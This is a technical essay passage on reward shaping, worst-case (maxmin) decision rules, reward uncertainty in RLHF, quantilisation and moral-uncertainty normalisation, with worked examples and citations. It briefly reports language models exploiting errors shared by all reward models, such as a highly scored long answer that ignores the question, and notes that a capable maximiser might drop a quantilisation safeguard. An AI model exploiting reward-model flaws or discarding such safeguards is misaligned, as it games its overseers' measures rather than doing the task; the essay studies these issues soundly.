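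In the short-cut example, suppose p₀ gives even odds that the short cut is clear. Let the clear short cut have a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0. Taking the short cut now earns the robot an immediate 5. If the short cut is clear, the robot later loses 10 of potential and receives 10 for the delivery, so its return is 5. If the short cut is flooded, its return is also 5.

| Rewards | Short cut if clear with probability 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Worst case | Main road |
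|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Shaped with the actual next state | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Shaped with the average under even odds | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Like an insurance policy, averaging adds 5 to the reward if the road is flooded and subtracts 5 if it is clear. The rewards no longer depend on whether the road is flooded, so the maxmin robot takes the short cut even though the state of the road is still ambiguous. Averaging can also mislead an expected-return maximiser. If the true probability is 0.2, it should take the main road, but with the averaged rewards it will take the short cut.

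*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) deals with this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where an algorithm watches an expert and infers rewards that would explain the expert's behaviour. Behaviour in a single environment isn't enough to distinguish the expert's true rewards from a shaped version of them. If the inferred rewards depend only on states and actions, any shaping in them is based on where each action led in the original environment. When the actions lead somewhere else, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and the rewards may produce bad behaviour. Fu and colleagues therefore split the learned function into a shaping term and a reward that depends only on the current state. In their experiments, rewards learned this way still led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour after large changes to the environment,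 while methods that ignored shaping failed.

They also state that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the current state. This seems too strong when rewards may depend on the next state. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward for the current state gives a reward that depends on s′. By the cancellation argument, this new reward has the same optimal policies as the original under any dynamics, as long as s′ is the state the agent actually reaches.

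Skalse and colleagues describe a more general kind of reward change behind this failure. An *S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's expected reward under the current transition model. For example, if a road is equally likely to be clear or flooded, a payment of 10 when it is clear and 0 when it is flooded can be replaced by 5 in both cases. They prove that if the transition probabilities for an action change, a redistribution that made no difference under the old probabilities can give the action any expected reward under the new ones. Suppose we subtract x from the robot's reward if the road is clear and add x if it is flooded. At even odds this has no effect on average, but if the road is clear with probability 0.2, the value of the short cut rises by 0.6x.

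*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of the expert's behaviour, the learned reward can be as wrong as possible in an environment almost identical to the one it was learned in. This result is about which rewards the data can't rule out, and is little guide to which one an algorithm is likely to learn. If the probability of a clear road changes from 0.5 to 0.49, the value of the short cut changes by only 0.02x, so x has to be 500 to shift it by 10. Keeping learned rewards within sensible bounds therefore limits the damage from small changes.

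More varied data also helps. At even odds, an expected reward of 5 for the short cut is consistent with many pairs of rewards, such as (10, 0) and (5, 5). A second expected reward at different odds would leave only one pair. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that rewards learned from at least two experts transfer to any dynamics if the experts' environments differ enough. Because demonstrations are expensive, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing which environments to watch experts in.

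Averaging is harmless if the designer recalculates the average whenever the model changes. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) makes this recalculation possible by making the transition model an explicit input to the shaped reward. A maxmin agent would need a separate average for each distribution in its set, which has the same effect as using the actual next state.

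The two halves of a shaping term can also fall out of step in other ways. Suppose the designer shapes with γ but the agent discounts by a different factor δ. Along each path, shaping then leaves

−Φ(s₀) + (γ − δ) Σ δ^t Φ(s_{t+1})

and the second term depends on which states the agent visits. A potential that changes during training is safe if the agent gives back exactly what it gained on arrival. Bahrpeyma warns that this can go wrong when an algorithm stores old experiences and learns from them again later. If it updates the potential of the state the agent entered but not of the state it left, the cancellation fails.

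### How an episode ends

A nonzero potential in the final state also changes the total reward. Müller and Kudenko stress that this applies even to episodes that the designer cuts short. If time runs out while the first robot is in the corridor, it keeps the potential it gained by entering, so a policy of waiting there until time runs out would earn a bonus. To prevent this, the last state before the cutoff must also have a potential of zero.

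Similarly, adding the same number to every reward does not add the same number to every return if episodes differ in length. With γ = 0.9, the first robot's return for going straight to the customer was 9. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, the delivery takes two steps and its return becomes 9 + 2 + 1.8 = 12.8. The return for never delivering the parcel becomes 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the robot stays out for ever.

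Potentials can make this shift the same for every policy. A potential of −20 in the depot and the corridor also adds 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2 to each ordinary step, but if the final state has a potential of zero, the delivery earns an extra 20. Every policy then gains exactly 20, so going straight to the customer now returns 9 + 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 29, and never delivering still returns 20.

Forbes and colleagues use a weaker condition, which allows shaping to leave a remainder at the end of an episode as long as its expected value doesn't depend on the agent's actions. This works for an expected-return maximiser, but not for a maxmin agent. For example, suppose an episode ends in rain or sunshine whatever the agent does, and the designer has given rainy endings a potential of 10. Every policy then gains 10 if it rains and nothing if it's sunny. If the models in the agent's set disagree about the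 chance of rain, this shift can reverse a choice, just as a hidden starting state can.

Designers increasingly rely on these guarantees because they no longer choose the potential by hand. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses a vision language model to judge which of two images is closer to the goal, and a second model learns the potential from these judgments. With the potential set to zero in every final state, a bad potential can slow learning but can't change which policy is best, so a small vision language model that often makes mistakes is good enough. The same reasoning would hold for a maxmin agent that can observe its starting state.

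A shift that does not change the best policy can still affect how long an agent takes to find it. Müller and Kudenko trained agents on a 25-by-25 grid, using the best achievable returns as potentials. Agents whose initial value estimates were all 1 or all −1 had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps, whereas agents that started at 0.01 learned quickly. Adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state can correct for a bad starting estimate, even though in theory it only shifts every return by the same amount.

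Research on shaping has focused more on learning speed than on cautious agents. Bahrpeyma's conditions for shaping outside the standard setting concern episodes that end, hidden states and groups of agents. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines shaping with worst-case choice, but its agent is unsure about the reward itself, which raises separate questions.

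### Agents that react to a common shift

If a rule isn't shift-invariant, shaping can change choices even when the agent knows its starting state. For example, the smooth rule with a square-root φ preferred a sure 7 to an ambiguous bet, but switched to the bet, by 28.0 to 27, when every utility rose by 20. Suppose an agent that follows this rule starts at the depot and can take either a short cut with the same returns and chances as the bet or a main road that returns 7. Without shaping, it takes the main road. A potential of −20 at the depot adds 20 to every return, so the agent takes the short cut instead.

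One remedy is to give the starting state a potential of zero, which the designer can do by subtracting Φ(s₀) from the potential of every state except the final ones. Shaping then leaves the return of every path unchanged, so it cannot affect choices made by a rule that depends only on total returns. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of shaping is the only change to the rewards that preserves every return, apart from changes to transitions that never occur.

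However, many agents value each state by the return they expect from there on, rather than comparing total returns, so every state is a new starting point. Suppose the depot and the final state have potentials of zero and every state in between has a potential of −20. The smooth-rule agent loses 20 when it leaves the depot and gets it back at the next step. If it works backwards, it values the short cut at 28.0 − 20 = 8.0 and the main road at 27 − 20 = 7, so it takes the short cut. Without shaping it would have taken the main road, even though shaping leaves the total return of every path unchanged.

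### Why step-by-step agents should be shift-invariant

This agent's choice depends on when a sure payment arrives, even though the timing doesn't change any total. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026) prove that only a shift-invariant agent can avoid this behaviour. Their theorem is about people who choose consumption plans over time when an uncertain shock occurs in each period, and it combines two requirements.

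Preferences are *recursive* if the agent can evaluate a plan one period at a time:

value of plan = u(today's consumption) + β × I(value of the rest of the plan)

Here β is the discount factor and I converts the uncertain future value into an equally good sure one. For a maxmin agent, I is the lowest expected value over a set of distributions. Preferences are *monotone* if the agent considers one plan at least as good as another whenever the first gives at least as much total discounted utility whatever shocks occur.

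In the proof, today's consumption increases until today's utility has risen by k. By the recursive formula, the value of the plan also rises by exactly k. A monotone agent considers only the total for each sequence of shocks, so any change that adds k to every total must raise the value by k, whether the extra k comes from today's consumption or from later periods. Marinacci and colleagues show that the function I in the one-period formula must be shift-invariant too, and that the result still holds if the agent learns from the shocks it observes.

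The argument doesn't extend to rescaling. If the agent is also uncertainty averse, the rules that satisfy the theorem's conditions are exactly the variational rules for choices over time, which include maxmin as a special case. So a designer who wants an ambiguity-averse agent that plans backwards and respects totals doesn't have to assume shift-invariance separately. Potential-based shaping is safe for such an agent whenever the agent knows its state and the final potential is zero.

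Shift-invariance alone doesn't make an agent stick to its plans, though. Marinacci and colleagues derive a further condition, which links how the agent evaluates a whole plan to how it evaluates the plan one period at a time. For an expected-utility maximiser, the condition is the rule that averaging in two stages gives the same answer as averaging once. A maxmin agent meets the condition only if its set of priors is rectangular.

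One could instead give up monotonicity. Marinacci and colleagues present this as necessary for letting ambiguity aversion vary with the level of utility while keeping the recursive formula. It may be justified in a model of human behaviour, since many of Baillon and Placido's subjects did react to upward shifts. It is harder to justify in a machine, because its designer could then change its behaviour just by giving the same rewards earlier or later.

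## What if the reward function itself is uncertain?

An agent can know exactly how its environment works and still not know what it should achieve there. Suppose a cleaning robot can't tell whether its owner cares about speed or about quiet, so it has two reward hypotheses. A quick clean returns 8 if the owner wants speed and 2 if the owner wants quiet, and a gentle clean returns 4 and 6. We can write these returns as (8, 2) and (4, 6), like the utility profiles of acts. If the robot has no basis for putting probabilities on the hypotheses, it can choose the policy whose lowest return is highest:

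max over π of [min over r in U of J(π, r)]

Here U is the set of hypotheses, and J(π, r) is the expected return of policy π if r is the true reward. The gentle clean guarantees 4 and the quick clean only 2, so the robot cleans gently. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) applies the same principle to a set of possible environments, under the name policy-centric pessimism. In its example, the agent gives up a negligible amount in one environment to avoid a loss of 1 in another.

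This is the maxmin rule with hypotheses in place of states, and its prior set contains every probability distribution over the hypotheses. Only common shifts are therefore crisp, and a hypothesis-specific shift can change the choice. For example, adding 10 to every return under the quiet hypothesis changes the quick clean to (8, 12) and the gentle clean to (4, 16), so the robot now cleans quickly. A robot that was sure its owner wanted quiet would clean gently with or without the added 10, because the constant doesn't change which clean is better under that hypothesis. The uncertain robot changes its choice because the quiet hypothesis is now never the worst case.

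If the robot can randomise, adding a constant changes its behaviour gradually. Cleaning quickly with probability q returns 4 + 4q under the speed hypothesis and 6 − 4q under the quiet one. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at q = 1/4, which guarantees 5. If we add c to all returns under the quiet hypothesis, the best q becomes (2 + c)/8, which rises from 0 to 1 as c goes from −2 to 6. The robot's behaviour therefore depends on the zero point of each hypothesis, and a designer who ignores these zero points sets that behaviour more or less by accident.

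### Removing shaping terms from the set

Potential-based shaping is one source of such constants. It lowers every policy's return by the average potential of the starting state, because the other potential terms cancel. Rewards that differ only by a shaping term therefore rank policies identically, but a set of hypotheses can contain many of them.

Zixuan Liu and colleagues try to remove this redundancy in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They start from the usual kind of uncertainty set, which contains every reward function within some distance of a base reward. To train a cautious agent on such a set, an algorithm alternates between improving the policy and searching for the reward under which that policy does worst. The search can waste effort moving between rewards that differ only by shaping. Liu and colleagues therefore group rewards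 that differ only by shaping into classes, pick one representative from each class, and search among the representatives. They call replacing a reward with its representative a projection.

Liu and colleagues' central theorem is that projection leaves every policy's lowest return unchanged, so the best worst-case value also stays the same. If the average potential of the starting state is zero, a reward and its representative give each policy the same return. Each policy therefore has the same collection of returns under the original set as under the set of representatives, with the same minimum. Liu and colleagues assume that the average is always zero. They say this loses no generality, because one can add a common starting state and set its potential to zero.

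Without this convention, replacing a reward by its representative adds a constant to every return, and that constant can differ between rewards. Such hypothesis-specific shifts can change a maxmin agent's choices.

The paper's own example shows how much this matters. An agent has two actions that lead to the same next state, and their rewards r₁ and r₂ can each be anything from 0 to 1. Shaping adds the same amount to both rewards. The paper suggests two ways to pick representatives. One fixes the reward of action 2 at zero, which gives (r₁ − r₂, 0). The other centres the rewards so that they sum to zero, which gives ((r₁ − r₂)/2, (r₂ − r₁)/2). The table gives the lowest expected reward of each policy when this is a one-step choice, with nothing to gain or lose afterwards.

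| Set of rewards | Action 1 | Action 2 | Even mix | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, both from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |
| Action 2 fixed at zero | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | Action 2 |
| Centred | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Even mix |

In the original set, both rewards can be zero at once, so no policy guarantees a reward above zero and the agent is indifferent. If we fix the reward of action 2 at zero, the reward of action 1 can fall to −1, so action 2 is the safe choice. If we centre the rewards, each action's reward can fall to −0.5, but an even mix of the two always gets 0.

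According to the theorem, all three rows should be the same, but they differ because these representatives break the convention. If the agent starts with a potential of zero and shaping subtracts r₂ from the reward of both actions, the next state must have a negative potential, so the agent gets r₂ back when it leaves that state. An agent that takes action 1 with probability q therefore receives q(r₁ − r₂) + r₂ in total, the same as without shaping. A one-step choice has no later reward, so the convention allows no shaping and the original set is already the set of representatives.

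The appendix doesn't always follow this convention. It proves that in a problem with a single state, shaping can only add the same constant to every action's reward, and that projection removes this constant. But the single state is also the starting state, so under the convention its potential is zero, and so is the constant. The appendix also derives the centred rewards of the two-action example by least squares, again without adding back what it subtracts.

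Another part of the appendix argues that projection greatly shortens the search. Suppose the set is a thin strip in which action 1 is better than action 2 by between 0.19 and 0.21. A blind search needs about 20 trials to find the worst difference to within 0.001, but about 16,000 to cover the whole strip as finely. However, a maxmin agent also cares about the position along the strip. Suppose we add a second strip, in which action 2 is better by between 0.19 and 0.21. With both strips in the set, the agent mixes evenly and guarantees 0.095. If we project by fixing the reward of action 2 at zero, the agent always takes action 2, so the shorter search solves a different decision problem.

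### What the experiments show

Liu and colleagues test worst-case search in a small grid world, where an agent must get from one corner to the opposite one. In each of 300 rounds, an adversary adjusts the rewards 20 times, staying within a distance of 5 from the base reward, and the agent then improves its policy. Training on representatives ended with a clearly higher worst-case return. Without projection, a persistent share of the adversary's adjustments went in shaping directions, which they attribute to noise and consider wasted.

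A less favourable explanation for the higher worst-case return is that the projection weakened the adversary. The appendix sets the potential of the starting cell to zero, but then describes the projection as removing every shaping term, including those that lower all returns by the same amount. Lowering all returns also lowers the worst-case return, so these adjustments may not have been wasted, and the adversary would have been weaker if the projection did remove them.

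For harder tasks the method avoids the search. With a suitable measure of distance between rewards, the lowest return over the set has a simple form:

min over r′ in U of J(π, r′) = J(π, r) + λΩ(π) − ε

Here r is the base reward, ε is the size of the set and λ is a positive weight. Depending on the measure, Ω is either a bonus for varied behaviour (the policy's entropy) or a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The algorithm then only has to project the base reward, and it learns the potential from the same experience as the policy.

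The tests covered five simulated robots, two Atari games and a robotic hand that manipulates a pen. Projection raised the average return by 17.6 per cent in the entropy version and by 39.0 per cent in the reference-policy version, and every task improved. Much of the second gain came from HalfCheetah, a running robot whose return more than doubled.

Another test added random bonuses during training that rewarded walking robots for moving backwards, then evaluated the robots on the original rewards. With the entropy version, projection raised the Walker2d robot's score from −259.6 to −188.1. Both scores are far below the 2,862 and 3,386 that the two methods reached without the bonuses. The one-legged Hopper improved much more, from 1,187 to 2,288.

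These gains probably have little to do with uncertainty about rewards. In theory, the projected base reward and the original one give every policy the same score apart from a constant, and with only one reward, that constant is a common shift. The benefit must come from faster or steadier learning within a fixed training time, as with ordinary shaping. A control experiment fits this explanation. Restoring the removed shaping term a quarter at a time lowered Walker2d's score at each step, from −188.1 to −259.6 overall. An untrained, random potential scored −226.2, with a margin of error wide enough to include the score without projection. So the learned potential helps, but the experiments don't show that removing redundant hypotheses makes an agent more cautious in a useful way.

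### Rewards learned from comparisons

Constants are harder to avoid when a system learns its rewards from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that for a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂

probability of preferring y₂ = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

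The predictions depend only on the difference in rewards between responses to the same prompt, so adding any constant C(x) to the rewards of all responses to a prompt x leaves the predictions unchanged, and more data of the same kind can't determine C(x).

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that such rewards exist exactly when the log odds of people's choices add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. For example, if the log odds are 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, they must be 2 for A over C. When such rewards exist, they are unique up to an additive constant.

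The missing constant becomes a problem when there is more than one reward model. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained several models on the same comparisons and combined their scores. They point out that if each model has its own C(x), the minimum and the median of the scores are "meaningless". The minimum may always come from one model on one prompt and from another model on the next, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the responses. The constants don't change how the mean ranks responses to a prompt, because they shift it by the same amount for every response. To make the other combinations usable, they added a small penalty in training that pushes the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero, which is another form of centring.

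Even with centred rewards, taking the minimum did worse than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Combining reward models made the results more robust, but language models still exploited errors that all the reward models shared. In one case, every reward model gave a high score to a long answer that didn't address the question. Worst-case choice protects against an error only if at least one hypothesis in the set doesn't share it.

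The constant can also matter with a single reward model. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, maximise the reward of a target population while keeping the average reward of a protected group above a floor. Suppose a policy gives the protected group an average of 2 and the floor is 1.5. Subtracting 1 from all of the group's rewards fits the same comparisons equally well but lowers the average to 1, which is below the floor. Latham and Moharrami note that requiring a minimum improvement over a baseline policy avoids this, although that is a different requirement from an absolute floor.

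### Subtracting a reference

Researchers on pessimistic preference learning use a similar comparison with a baseline. They want a system that learns from a fixed set of preference comparisons and doesn't trust high rewards where it has little data. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a problem with four actions in which an agent that acts on its best estimate of the rewards loses at least 0.1 on average, however much data it has. A pessimistic agent's loss shrinks towards zero as the data accumulate.

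Their pessimistic agent considers every reward function that fits the comparisons well enough. Each action has a list of features φ, and its reward is the weighted sum θ·φ. The agent doesn't know the weights θ exactly, so it maximises

min over θ in Θ of the average of θ·(φ − v)

where Θ is the set of plausible weights and v is a reference vector, for which Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common feature vector in the data. They say that subtracting v doesn't change the resulting policy and only improves the guarantee. For a single θ that is correct, since θ·v is the same for every action. Inside the minimum, however, θ·v varies between hypotheses, so subtracting it can change the choice.

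The paper's own example of why v is useful also shows this. Two actions have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparisons between them show how much people value the feature that only action 1 has, but not how much they value the shared feature. An action's worst case is its estimated reward minus a penalty, which is larger when the comparisons cover its features poorly. Suppose the estimate puts action 1 ahead by 0.3, the penalty has a weight of 0.5, and the algorithm's smoothing constant is 0.01. Without a reference, the penalties are 5.02 for action 1 and 5.00 for action 2, so action 1 wins by 0.28. Almost all of both penalties comes from uncertainty about the shared feature, which is irrelevant to the choice, and this obscures the uncertainty that should have made the agent careful. If v is the feature vector of action 2, the shared feature cancels, the penalties become 0.50 and 0, and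 action 2 wins by 0.20.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to general reward functions, including neural networks. Their algorithm keeps every reward function whose fit to the comparisons is close to the best, and then chooses

max over π of min over r of [J(π, r) − average of r under a reference distribution]

Zhan and colleagues explain that the reference is necessary because the data limit the uncertainty about differences in reward but not about the reward of any single course of action. If r fits the comparisons, so does r plus a constant, and subtracting the reference's reward makes the two equivalent. They recommend using the distribution that produced one side of the comparisons as the reference.

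*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) deals with the constant differently. It looks for a single reward function that fits the comparisons while keeping the best achievable return low. Subtracting a constant from all rewards would lower that return without affecting the fit, so the method has to rule this out. Its update formula does so by, in effect, setting the average reward of a chosen calibration policy to zero.

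*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the standard approach as using a conservative reward that is very probably below the true value. One such reward subtracts a penalty from a single estimate instead of taking the minimum over many. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) studies a version in which the penalty depends only on how well the data cover a policy. Its proof shows that centring the rewards for each prompt then leaves the pessimistic policy unchanged, because with only one estimate, centring shifts every policy's value by the same constant.

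### Three things to subtract

Maxmin, pessimism relative to a reference policy, and minimax regret all fit one formula:

max over π of min over r in U of [J(π, r) − B(r)]

The three rules differ only in B(r), the baseline they subtract from a policy's return J(π, r). Maxmin subtracts nothing. Pessimism relative to a reference subtracts the reference policy's return under r, and minimax regret subtracts the best return any policy could achieve under r. A hypothesis-specific shift changes the reference's return and the best return by the same amount as J(π, r), so it cancels in these two rules but not in maxmin.

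Suppose the cleaning robot has a current routine that serves as its reference, and can also do a balanced clean. For simplicity, we assume it can't randomise.

| Policy | Return if the owner wants speed | Return if the owner wants quiet | Lowest return | Lowest gain over current routine | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current routine | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Quick clean | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
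| Balanced clean | 6 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Gentle clean | 4 | 6 | 4 | −3 | 4 |

Maxmin picks the gentle clean, pessimism relative to the current routine picks the quick clean, and minimax regret picks the balanced clean. If we add 10 to every return under the quiet hypothesis, the last two columns stay the same, but the lowest returns become 7, 8, 6 and 4, so maxmin switches to the quick clean.

The same comparison explains the table of worst cases for two actions. Fixing the reward of action 2 at zero has the same effect as using action 2 as the reference, and centring has the same effect as using an even mix. A researcher who normalises rewards before taking a minimum has therefore chosen a reference policy, perhaps without noticing. Minimax regret also selects the even mix in this example, because either action alone could turn out worse than the other by 1, while the mix can fall short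 by only 0.5. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) similarly describes how randomising between two options with equal regret halves the regret.

An agent that compares policies with a reference policy can always fall back on the reference, so the policy it chooses is at least as good as the reference under every hypothesis in the set. Maxmin doesn't guarantee this. In the table, the maxmin policy is worse than the current routine by 3 if the owner wants speed. But using a reference policy makes the choice depend on which reference is used. If the current routine had returned (2, 5), the lowest gains of the quick, balanced and gentle cleans would have been −3, −2 and 1, and the robot would have cleaned gently. Minimax regret doesn't require a reference policy, but adding an option to the menu can change the choice between the others.

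Maxmin without a reference is defensible when the zero points are meaningful. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on ratings of single responses, such as labels for factual accuracy, have no missing constant. If all the hypotheses measure harm on one scale, an agent may reasonably give priority to a hypothesis under which all its options are bad, and subtracting a reference would discard that information. Rewards learned only from pairwise comparisons don't contain this information, so there is little reason to use maxmin on them without a reference.

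### Error budgets and the scale of reward

Multiplying every reward hypothesis by the same positive number doesn't change a maxmin agent's choice. But designers seldom list the hypotheses. Instead, they specify one estimated reward and a bound on its error. If they rescale the estimate but not the bound, the choice can change.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation as a way to stop an agent from optimising too hard. The agent starts from a reference distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, and picks at random from, say, the best tenth of them instead of taking the best one. An expected-utility maximiser has no reason to do this, because a mixture is never better than its best component, so a capable one might drop the restriction if it could. But an agent that considers the worst case over a set of reward functions, which infra-Bayesian theory calls an *infrafunction*,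 can have a good reason to randomise.

Let R be the estimated reward and ν the reference distribution. Suppose all the agent knows about the true reward V is that its average error is within a budget ε:

Σ ν(x) |R(x) − V(x)| ≤ ε

This allows a huge error on a rare action. If the agent picks action x with probability μ(x), the most damaging error is concentrated on the action for which μ(x)/ν(x) is largest. Lowering that action's reward by ε/ν(x) uses up the whole budget and costs the agent εμ(x)/ν(x). The worst-case value is therefore

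Σ μ(x)R(x) − ε × (largest value of μ(x)/ν(x))

To keep the last term small, the agent has to limit how much more often it picks any action than the reference distribution does. The best way to do this is to pick from the top of the reference distribution in proportion to ν, which is quantilisation. (With some budgets, the last action to be included gets a smaller share.)

Suppose ten equally likely actions have estimated rewards from 1 to 10, and the budget is 0.5. An even mix of the top k actions includes each of them 10/k times as often as the reference distribution does, so its worst-case value is 5/k below its estimated value. The table gives the worst-case values for several mixes when we rescale the estimated rewards and keep the budget fixed.

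| Estimated rewards multiplied by | Best action only | Top two | Top three | Top four | All ten | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4 | −1.55 | −0.77 | −0.40 | 0.05 | All ten |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 7.33 | 7.25 | 5 | Top three |
| 2 | 15 | 16.5 | 16.33 | 15.75 | 10.5 | Top two |
| 10 | 95 | 92.5 | 88.33 | 83.75 | 54.5 | Best action |

With the original rewards, the agent mixes evenly over the top three actions. No uneven mixture does better. Moving a little probability from the third action to the best two, for example, lowers the value. If we multiply the rewards by ten, the agent always takes the best action, and the safeguard disappears. If we divide them by ten, the agent copies the reference distribution.

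This is consistent with the scale-invariance of maxmin. Multiplying every possible V by ten, along with R, would also raise the budget tenfold, to 5, and the agent would go back to the top three. The budget is an amount of reward, like the ambiguity cost in the variational rule, so an analyst who changes units has to convert it too.

The shape of the set also matters. If we limit the error on each action to 0.5, instead of limiting the average error, the worst case lowers every action's reward by 0.5. The ranking doesn't change, so the agent chooses the action with the highest estimated reward, however the rewards are scaled.

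Subtracting a reference does not change the choice in the original example. If the agent compares each mixture with the reference distribution, the penalty becomes ε times the largest value of |μ(x)/ν(x) − 1|, and unknown constants in V cancel. In the worst case, the top three actions are then worth 2.33 more than the reference, compared with 2 for the top two and 2.25 for the top four. Quantilisation is therefore a sensible response even when the rewards come from comparisons.

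The training of language models contains a similar parameter. The usual objective is the average reward minus λ times the policy's relative entropy with respect to a reference policy. The best policy gives each response y the probability

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/λ)

Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the trained policy unchanged, because the constant cancels when we make the probabilities sum to 1, but rescaling the rewards does change the policy. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 1 and 0. If λ is 1, the trained policy gives the better response with probability 0.73. If we multiply the rewards by ten, that probability rises to 0.99995 unless we also raise λ to 10. So when a researcher compares two reward models at the same λ, differences in the results may reflect the models' reward scales more than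 their quality.

Human comparisons do determine a scale for the reward, but the scale depends on how consistently people choose. In the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 1 in reward means that people prefer the better response 73 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues mention dividing all the rewards by a temperature, which is higher when choices are less consistent, and they set it to 1. If one group of raters has the same preferences as another but twice the temperature, the reward model will learn differences half as large from that group. At the same λ, the trained policy then stays closer to the reference. Some extra caution is reasonable when the data are few and noisy, but this caution remains however many comparisons the raters make.

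## What must be comparable between moral theories?

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true has one value per theory for each option, much as an agent with several reward hypotheses has one return per hypothesis. To choose, she has to weigh one theory's values against another's. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a choice about whether to halve average wellbeing in order to quadruple the number of people. This is wrong if average utilitarianism is true, but not doing it is wrong if total utilitarianism is true, because total wellbeing would double. Neither theory determines which mistake would be worse, and several philosophers have concluded that such comparisons are never, or almost never, possible.

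If a moral theory ranks risky options in line with expected utility, then, as with a single agent's utilities, adding the same constant to all its values or multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. This makes two theories hard to compare, because an analyst can triple one theory's values, or add a constant to them, without changing the other's. A rule for choosing under moral uncertainty must either give the same choices after such changes or come with a reason to prefer one set of numbers.

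### One choice under four rules

Suppose option A is worth 10 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2, while option B is worth 4 on both. The agent's credence, or degree of belief, is one half in each theory. She could maximise expected value, minimise her largest regret, or apply maxmin to the two theories. She could also use the *Nash product*, which comes from the theory of bargaining. It measures each theory's value from a baseline called the *disagreement point*, raises each gain to the power of the agent's credence, and multiplies the results:

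(v₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (v₂ − d₂)^p₂

For now, let both baselines stay fixed at zero. The table gives the score of A, then that of B, and the choice.

| Rule | A (10, 0), B (4, 4) | Add 20 to theory 2: A (10, 20), B (4, 24) | Triple theory 2: A (10, 0), B (4, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5, 4: A | 15, 14: A | 5, 8: B |
| Largest regret | 4, 6: A | 4, 6: A | 12, 6: B |
| Maxmin | 0, 4: B | 10, 4: A | 0, 4: B |
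| Nash product | 0, 4: B | 14.1, 9.8: A | 0, 6.9: B |

Adding 20 to theory 2's utilities is a hypothesis-specific shift. It reverses the maxmin choice, as it did for the cleaning robot, but cancels under expected value and regret. Tripling theory 2's utilities raises the difference between the options on that theory from 4 to 12. This is more than the difference of 6 on theory 1, so expected value and regret both switch to B.

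Maxmin's choice stays the same after the tripling here only because A is worth 0 on theory 2, which tripling leaves at 0. Suppose instead that option C is worth (10, 3) and option D is worth (4, 5). Maxmin picks D, by 4 to 3. Tripling theory 2's values makes C worth (10, 9) and D worth (4, 15), so maxmin picks C, by 9 to 4. Tripling cannot reverse a choice made by the Nash product with baselines of zero, because it multiplies every option's score by the same factor.

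### Units and levels

Economists faced this problem earlier, when comparing people rather than theories. Amartya Sen set up a framework in which a rule takes everyone's utility functions and ranks the social options. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) classifies such rules by which changes of utility leave the ranking unchanged. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) applies the framework to moral theories, treating each theory as a person and the agent's credence in it as that person's weight.

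The framework separates two kinds of comparison between theories. A comparison of *units* compares differences in value, such as when the choice between A and B matters one and a half times as much on theory 1 as on theory 2. A comparison of *levels* compares the values themselves, such as when A on theory 1 is better than B on theory 2. Either can be meaningful without the other.

d'Aspremont and Gevers start from three conditions. The ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two. An option that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better overall. And it makes no difference which person has which utility. Now suppose the ranking must also survive a separate shift for each person, combined with a common rescaling. The only rule left is to add up utilities. This adapts Milnor's result for choice without probabilities, where ignoring state-dependent shifts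 also left only totals. Minimax regret ignores the shifts too, but it avoids this conclusion because its ranking of two options can depend on a third.

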